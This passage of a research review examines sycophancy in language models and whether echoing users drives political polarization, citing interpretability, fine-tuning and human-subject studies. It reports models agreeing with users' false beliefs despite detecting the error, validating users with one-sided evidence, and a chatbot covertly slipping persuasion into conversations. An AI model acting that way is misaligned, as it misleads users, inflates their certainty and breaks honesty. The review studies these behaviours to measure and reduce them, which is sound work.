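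To look for a shared mechanism, the team set 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero in each of two small models, choosing weights that supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources. Their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. When the team repeated the selection with new examples of sycophancy, it found 70% to 85% of the same weights, compared with about a third when it used examples of deference to reliable sources. The two behaviors therefore share only some of these weights, which fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that researchers can suppress deference to a source without removing much deference to the user.

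*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Atwell and colleagues that found models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayesian reasoning justifies. This Bayesian standard is harder to apply to politics. A user's party membership is almost no evidence about whether a tax will work, so a model that changes its assessment of the tax because of it is updating too much. The model can still reasonably choose examples that matter to that user. A post with a new argument or statistic may justify a change of position, but the October test covered only questions with right answers.

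### Evidence from inside the models

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) told seven models of similar size that the user believed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On average, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time. They may have done so partly because the prompt mentioned the answer, as seen with "One of the listed options is B".

Wang, Li and colleagues translated the activations at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into a provisional answer. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model's preference for the correct answer grew stronger in the middle and later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer became dominant around layer 19 of 32. The correct answer never had a strong lead in these runs, so the opinion seems to have stopped the usual preference from forming. The researchers instead describe the effect as an override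 of learned knowledge.

Copying activations from runs without the opinion into runs with it reduced agreement, and copying them in the other direction increased it. In Llama, the swap was in the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so the result gives little evidence about where the shift begins.

All seven models followed an opinion more when it was introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe". Two of them, Pythia and OPT, are base models, so RLHF cannot be the only reason that a user's own opinion carries extra weight.

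Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for signs that models detect a user's error. In 12 open models, many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) were active both when a model judged a false statement and when a user pressed it to accept one. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway.

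This conclusion does not extend directly to opinions, which need not contain an error. Agreeing with opinions involved some of the same heads as agreeing with factual errors, but the heads produced a largely unrelated signal. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that factual and opinion sycophancy had similar representations in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 8B. A method that reduces agreement with factual errors might therefore not reduce political echoing.

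### Training models to sound warm

A model can become more agreeable without being trained on people's ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while aiming to keep their content. They then trained five models on the new replies with supervised fine-tuning.

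The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, so most of it is a general loss of accuracy and roughly 4 points are extra deference to the user's belief. When users expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points even without a false belief.

Fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The team trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same replies, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge.

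Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together in human writing, so training a model on one also strengthens the other. This explanation is consistent with how models learn by predicting text. Rewriting the training examples in a warmer style may also have softened some disagreements, in which case the models learned agreement directly from the examples. Either way, a developer could increase sycophancy by choosing a friendlier style, even without rewarding agreement.

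### Echoing when the other party is an AI

Text prediction and in-context updating should both lead models to echo other AIs as well as people. A model that continues familiar patterns should treat a machine-written post like a human one unless the writing differs, and a model that treats claims as evidence should follow another AI to the extent that the AI seems reliable. A model that agreed only to win human approval would have little reason to echo an AI, but RLHF could still contribute if it creates a general habit of agreeing with users. Agents often receive one another's messages where a chatbot would receive its user's, so the habit could carry over.

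In the author-label experiments by Soffer and colleagues and by Bajaj and Tiganj, a source's apparent competence mattered more than whether it was human, which fits in-context updating better than approval-seeking.

Text prediction may explain some of the conformity in the groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied. Each agent saw a list of the others' opinions, so the majority opinion was also the phrase that appeared most often in the prompt. Showing agents only the total for each opinion, with each opinion named once, would remove the repetition.

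On Reddit, a model seeking approval should side with the person who asked for the reply, not with the post. The reported lean towards posts by both people and models would support the other two explanations, but this evidence is weak because the detector and slant score are unreliable.

A better test would give the base, fine-tuned and final versions of an open model the same pairs of opposing posts, labelled as written by a person or an AI. If the base version echoed people and AIs equally and the final version echoed people more, later training would be the likely cause.

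### Remedies that change the model

Further training can reduce sycophancy. Pandey used DPO to reduce it by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma 2 2B. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B kept the base model, changed the later training, and reduced sycophancy about tenfold.

The shared heads remained in these models, and Pandey describes this as masking the circuit without removing it. But switching off those heads in Gemma made sycophancy worse, so they seem to help a model avoid agreeing with false claims, and a successful remedy would probably need to keep them.

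Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose changing the reward instead. They derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false claims that would stop RLHF from increasing such agreement. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/λ) for agreeing and disagreeing answers, the penalty is

λ · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. In the worked example, it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which cancels the reward advantage and leaves agreement at 50%. They have not tested the penalty in a full training run, although earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that a similar one reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers.

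The penalty would not remove any echoing present before RLHF. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out counterarguments. The method assumes that the user's claim is false, so for political opinions developers would have to decide which agreement to penalise.

Reducing sycophancy often makes models more stubborn. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad reduced deference to users through instructions or changes to activations, the models also deferred less to reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the leading models and 0.90 in the open ones.

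Models may be able to avoid much of this trade-off. Yao, Parihar and colleagues wanted a model to keep firmly held answers after a bare objection, give more weight to credible sources, and yield less when it was more certain. No model they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one. When a user responded by suggesting a different answer, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct almost always gave up its least certain answers, but gave up its most certain ones only about a quarter of the time.

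Yang and colleagues recommend selecting pretraining and fine-tuning data that contain less sycophancy. They did not train a model on such data, so the benefit is unknown. Users who cannot retrain a model can instead rewrite their prompts as questions and, for agents, require structured messages.

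## Whether echoing drives people apart

Echoing could drive people apart by making political text more partisan, making people's beliefs more extreme or more confident, or making the two camps more hostile to each other. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, someone who posts a chatbot's strongly worded reply may still hold the mild opinion they started with. Models also sometimes strengthen a stance when they relay it, which makes text more partisan without any echoing. Wang and colleagues reported more partisan text and less hostility on Reddit over the same months, but they did not measure beliefs.

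Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues wrote in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that it was unclear whether personalised AI would increase polarization. Several teams have since run large experiments on people, and their results seem to conflict.

### How echoing replies add up

Suppose that people use models to write replies on a forum, and that the replies echo the posts they answer. When the post comes from the replier's own camp, the reply shifts outward (away from the centre) by an average of a. When it comes from the other camp, the reply shifts inward by b. If a share h of the replies stays within the camp, then

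net shift = h·a − (1 − h)·b.

The net shift is positive when h is greater than b/(a + b), which is one half if a and b are equal. For example, if 70% of replies stay within the camp and both shifts are 0.1 on a scale from −2 to +2, the net shift is 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04 outward. If this happens in both camps, the distance between them grows by 0.08. Averaged over all replies, the change would be much smaller, because people write most replies unaided. If 5% were LLM-assisted, the distance would grow by 0.004.

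Wang and colleagues make a similar argument in words, and conclude that reinforcement within camps outweighs moderation between them. Like the formula, this conclusion assumes that people answer the same posts as they would without a model, and that nobody's later posts respond to the shifted replies. Doubling one camp's net shift to get the distance between the camps, as above, also requires h, a and b to be the same in both camps.

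When one camp is larger, the two are unlikely to have the same h. In a forum where 80% of authors are liberal and everyone answers posts at random, liberals answer other liberals 80% of the time, and conservatives answer other conservatives 20% of the time. If a and b are both 0.1, liberals' replies shift 0.06 outward and conservatives' replies shift 0.06 inward, so both camps move towards the liberal end and the distance between them stays the same. But 68% of all replies stay within a camp, and anyone who used that figure as h for both camps would wrongly conclude that they had moved apart.

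When a and b are equal, the change in distance between the camps therefore depends on whether people answer their own side more often than they would by chance. On Reddit, they may answer it less often. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) compared exchanges about the 2016 US election with a model of random interactions. Supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump answered each other more than the random model predicted, and Clinton supporters were especially likely to answer Trump supporters. If LLM-assisted replies followed that pattern, equal shifts would bring the camps slightly closer together.

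*Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) describes exchanges between the same two groups as "far from the norm". Both findings can be true, because exchanges between the groups can be uncommon overall but still more common than chance would predict.

The two shifts may not be equal either. Suppose the camps' average positions are +1 and −1, and a model moves each reply a fifth of the way from its author's usual position to the post's. When an author at +1 answers an average post from the same camp, the reply does not move, since the post is also at +1. When the same author answers a post at −1, the reply moves 0.4 inward. This kind of echoing brings the camps together unless everybody answers only their own side.

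Echoing would push the camps apart only if something made *a* larger. This could happen if posts are more extreme than the people who answer them. With posts at +1.5 and −1.5, for instance, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, so at least 83% of replies would have to stay within the camp for the camps to move apart. A model might also take a more extreme position than the post it answers. Or people writing unaided might often quibble with their allies, and a model that left out the quibbles would make their replies more partisan.

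### Why agreement can make people more certain

Even moderate replies could make readers more confident. Batista and Griffiths show how this can happen to a person who reasons correctly from a chatbot's evidence but is mistaken about how the chatbot chose it.

In their model, a person has some initial data, d₀, and forms a hypothesis, h*, about how the world works. The person tells the chatbot the hypothesis and receives further data. An unbiased chatbot draws these data from the true process. The person updates by Bayes' rule,

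p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀),

and, after enough rounds, settles on the hypothesis that best matches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws data from p(d | h*), so it supplies the examples that the person would expect to see if the hypothesis were true. The person applies the same rule, but is now treating the chatbot's agreement as news about the world.

Suppose a bus subsidy does not increase ridership, but a group of people have no idea whether it does. They know that 70% of studies would find an increase if the subsidy works, and 30% would if it doesn't. Half of them guess that it works and half that it doesn't, and each asks a chatbot for ten studies. With typical draws of studies, they would end up as follows.

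| | Confidence that it works, among those who guessed yes | Among those who guessed no |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 50% | 50% |
| Unbiased chatbot (three of ten studies find an increase) | 3% | 3% |
| Sycophantic chatbot (seven or three of ten, to fit the guess) | 97% | 3% |

The sycophantic chatbot turns a group of undecided people into two confident camps. Their average confidence is still 50%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that people's beliefs, averaged over the hypotheses they might state and the data they might receive, are the same after the conversation as before it, although each person grows more certain.

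People in this model err only because they believe the chatbot's examples are a fair sample, not because they want to be proved right. A person who knew that the chatbot chose studies to fit the guess would ignore the balance of those studies and stay at 50%.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a GPT-5.1 chatbot supplied another sequence that followed the rule. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule.

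| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did worst, and it raised confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic versions did. Random sequences led to five times as many discoveries. But the most direct test of the model compared sequences that fitted the guess with sequences that did not, and the difference was only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

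The ordinary chatbot may also have chosen sequences such as 8-10-12 because they continue the pattern of 2-4-6, rather than because the participant had guessed that pattern. Either cause would have the same effect on the participant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unrepresentative examples mislead people, but weaker evidence that a tendency to agree produced those examples. The number puzzle also has no political side, so participants had no loyalty to their guesses.

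Repeated conversations could strengthen the effect. United Nations University summarises a related model by Chandra and colleagues, in which each validation leads the user to put forward a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot then validates. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can spiral this way.

### Conversations about politics and personal conflicts

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on political beliefs in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people in total, they measured participants' attitudes before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs of these experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

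| Participants | Topics | Models | Versions of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Ordinary, validating, challenging, or talking about cats and dogs |
| 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | The same four |
| 1,183 | Political issues | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Validating or challenging, each with or without facts, plus a control |

Chatbots that validated people made their attitudes more extreme and certain, and chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for most of people's enjoyment. People also tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

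The team had told the validating chatbots to affirm the participant's perspective, so their results show what a strongly agreeable model can do. The results for the ordinary chatbots are more relevant to everyday use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, write that these experiments found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version from 2025 covers two of these experiments and gives the size of the effects on scales from 1 to 7.

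| | Belief in being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 804 people imagining themselves in a written dispute | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| 800 people discussing a real conflict of their own | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live conversations, belief in being in the right was 25% higher, and willingness to make amends 10% lower, among people who received sycophantic answers than among people who received answers that did not take their side. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's perspective. According to The Decoder, telling participants that an answer came from an AI did not reduce its influence.

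Neither experiment involved politics, and each participant was on only one side of a dispute. The results are evidence that agreement can increase conviction, which is one part of polarization. They matter more for polarization when both sides consult the same kind of model, because several chatbots often tell each party to a conflict that they did nothing wrong.

### Decisions that moved closer together

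Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, even though it was measurably sycophantic. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes but causes inflation. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, talked with one the researchers had told to be more supportive, or decided without a conversation.

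The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers measured sycophancy by counting the arguments a chatbot raised for and against the participant's leaning. The last column below shows the gap between the average choices of participants who had leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations (SD) of the choices made without a chatbot.

| | Share of arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between opposed groups |
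|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect compared with no conversation. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, and only one decision, about how much to pay for coffee, showed even marginally significant divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart.

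Regression to the mean cannot explain the result, because the control group also stated a leaning before choosing, and the effect would have narrowed the gap equally with and without a chatbot. Random errors caused by the conversation are also unlikely to explain it, because people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot chose more accurately, by 0.12 SD, when there was a correct answer. Convergence is harder to call an improvement when there was no correct answer, since people may have adopted some of the chatbot's preferences.

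### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team compared. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one and found that sycophancy increased conviction. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more sycophantic chatbot also left opposed groups 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary one did. But neither of their chatbots left people further apart than they would have been with no chatbot. Making a model more agreeable can therefore be harmful even if talking to that model is harmless on balance.

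The content of an answer also seems to matter more than its tone. One-sided facts were the main influence on political attitudes in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues. In the decision experiment, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far people converged than agreement or flattery, and people converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts. The number puzzle results are consistent with this, because participants whose chatbot only praised them found the rule slightly more often than those whose chatbot chose sequences to fit their guess.

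An agreeable answer can still contain information the user didn't have. In the decision experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning. Political answers may be less balanced, because the models Fu and colleagues tested often left out one side's case when they knew the user's politics and opinion.

The kind of question affects how much a model can add. A chatbot can calculate the best answer to an investment problem, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel, so in the experiments on personal conflicts it could offer little besides agreement or a different interpretation. Politics falls somewhere in between, because a model may give the user a lot of new information about a policy, but the user may reject information that conflicts with party loyalty. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between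 decisions with and without a correct answer, but they caution that topics closer to people's identities could give different results.

Users may also correct for a chatbot's habit of agreeing. In a second model, Conlon and Schwardmann suppose that an AI has useful information and slants it towards what the user already thinks. A user who expects the right amount of slant can subtract it and keep the information. Only unexpected slant has an effect, which would explain why the extra-sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often. But people regarded validating political chatbots as unbiased, which suggests that many do not make this correction on politics.

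The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about users. Batista and Griffiths assume that people take the chatbot's examples at face value, and Conlon and Schwardmann assume that experienced users do not. An experiment could test both assumptions by telling half the participants exactly how the chatbot selects its evidence. If people become more certain because they don't know how the evidence was selected, telling them should remove most of the increase.

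### Whether people choose agreeable models

If people prefer models that agree with them, short experiments could understate the long-term effects. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred chatbots that validated them to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

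Conlon and Schwardmann instead found a slight preference for the less sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this second difference was only marginally significant. But the ordinary chatbot already agreed with users most of the time. People may like agreement but still find a chatbot less useful when it offers little else.

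Companies do not seem to be making models steadily more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but the imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. Participants were no more likely to ask for a chatbot on decisions where it produced less convergence. These findings concern economic decisions, and people might choose differently when they want support in a political argument.

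### The case that chatbots moderate political views

A stronger claim is that chatbots pull people towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch reported in the March 2026 *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the major chatbots steered conversations away from the most extreme positions. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the analysis covered 61 topics from a large American election survey. The chatbots discussed each topic with simulated users, half of whom had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. On average, chatbots that had information about a user's politics still steered hardline partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs.

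This analysis used simulated users, so it did not measure whether real people's opinions changed. It shows that chatbots' answers are more moderate than the views of committed partisans, but a chatbot can echo its users and still be more moderate than they are. For example, even the flagship model that echoed most in the tests by Botas and colleagues answered sceptical prompts, which averaged 19% confidence, with about 41% confidence, and credulous prompts, which averaged 78%, with about 59%.

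Whether such replies moderate people's views depends on how people use them. If both users moved a fifth of the way towards the reply they received, the sceptic would rise from 19% to about 23% and the believer would fall from 78% to about 74%. Echoing would reduce this convergence but not reverse it. But if the believer treated the reply as independent support, their confidence could rise above 78%. The first response resembles what happened in the decision experiment, and Batista and Griffiths describe the second. Comparing chatbots' answers with users' starting positions cannot show which response occurs.

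### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Participants in laboratory experiments always have a political conversation, but ordinary users may not. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. In most of these, the user wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and did not express an opinion. The collections are not representative of all users, but at that rate, someone who started ten conversations a week would have about 20 political ones a year.

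In Verasight's March 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, *Views on AI in elections*, 56% of respondents never used chatbots to learn about politics, and about 8% used them to gather information to win an argument. This small group may be particularly relevant to LLM-assisted replies on forums.

The largest field experiment measured persuasion instead of echoing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of these arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved attitudes by 0.36 SD.

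The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated participants never saw it mentioned, even after the team added features to encourage economic topics. But even among people who received the arguments because of the treatment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation.

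Few conversations with an echoing chatbot would be political either, so its average effect on the public could be small even if each political conversation had a noticeable effect. But the comparison is limited, because Velez and colleagues had their chatbot slip an argument into conversations about other subjects, whereas echoing occurs when users have already raised a political subject and revealed a view. Their participants also noticed the pressure. They rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. People whose chatbot agrees with them may not have that reason to stop using it.

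Political conversations also become more partisan after some events. Zu found that after news organisations called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, while comparable messages from other countries did not. A model that echoes its users would then have more extreme views to echo. But the change began with users, so a rise in partisan text after an event is not by itself evidence that models caused it.

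### Hostility and who appears to agree

Agreement can reduce partisan hostility if it seems to come from a member of the other party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. They independently varied whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant. Affective polarization, measured from participants' feelings towards both parties, averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

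| Chatbot's party and position | Affective polarization, compared with an agreeing member of one's own party |
|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points |

When a member of the other party agreed with them, people felt warmer towards that party. When a member of their own party disagreed, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties narrowed, mainly because they felt colder towards their own. The effect of disagreement from a member of the other party disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Participants' own views on the issue did not change measurably in any condition, so hostility can fall without people's views moving closer together.

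These results suggest echoing across party lines could reduce hostility. On a forum, an LLM-assisted reply in which a conservative agrees with a liberal's post resembles the condition with the largest effect, while agreement between people on the same side resembles the comparison condition. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement from one's own side raises hostility, lowers it or has no effect. The effects on hostility were no longer significant in a second survey, which 1,627 of the participants completed at least four weeks later.

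*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) also finds, as its title indicates, that conversations with AI can improve relations between political opponents. Models can also help when people are talking to each other. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model suggested less adversarial wording to people with opposing views on gun control. The suggestions were not meant to make them agree. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the quality of the conversation improved and they had more respect for each other's right to disagree.

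### People who read the replies

None of these experiments measures how an echoing reply affects people who only read the exchange. In the chatbot experiments, the person who reads the agreement is the one who expressed the view. On a forum, thousands of other people may read a reply to one person, and many of them may disagree with the original post or have no opinion about it.

A series of agreeing replies might make a view look more popular than it is, make its supporters more confident, or irritate its opponents. If some of the replies appear to come from opponents, readers might instead conclude that the two sides are less divided than they had thought. Chatbot users may also discount agreement because they know chatbots tend to agree, but forum readers usually do not know that a model wrote the reply.

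Researchers could show readers the same political posts with either unaided or LLM-assisted replies, equal in number and length. They would tell half of each group which replies a model had helped to write. They would then measure readers' positions, how certain they were, how many people they thought shared the post's view, and how they felt about each camp. Comparing these groups with a third that saw no replies would show whether echoing pushed readers apart or only brought them together less than unaided replies did.
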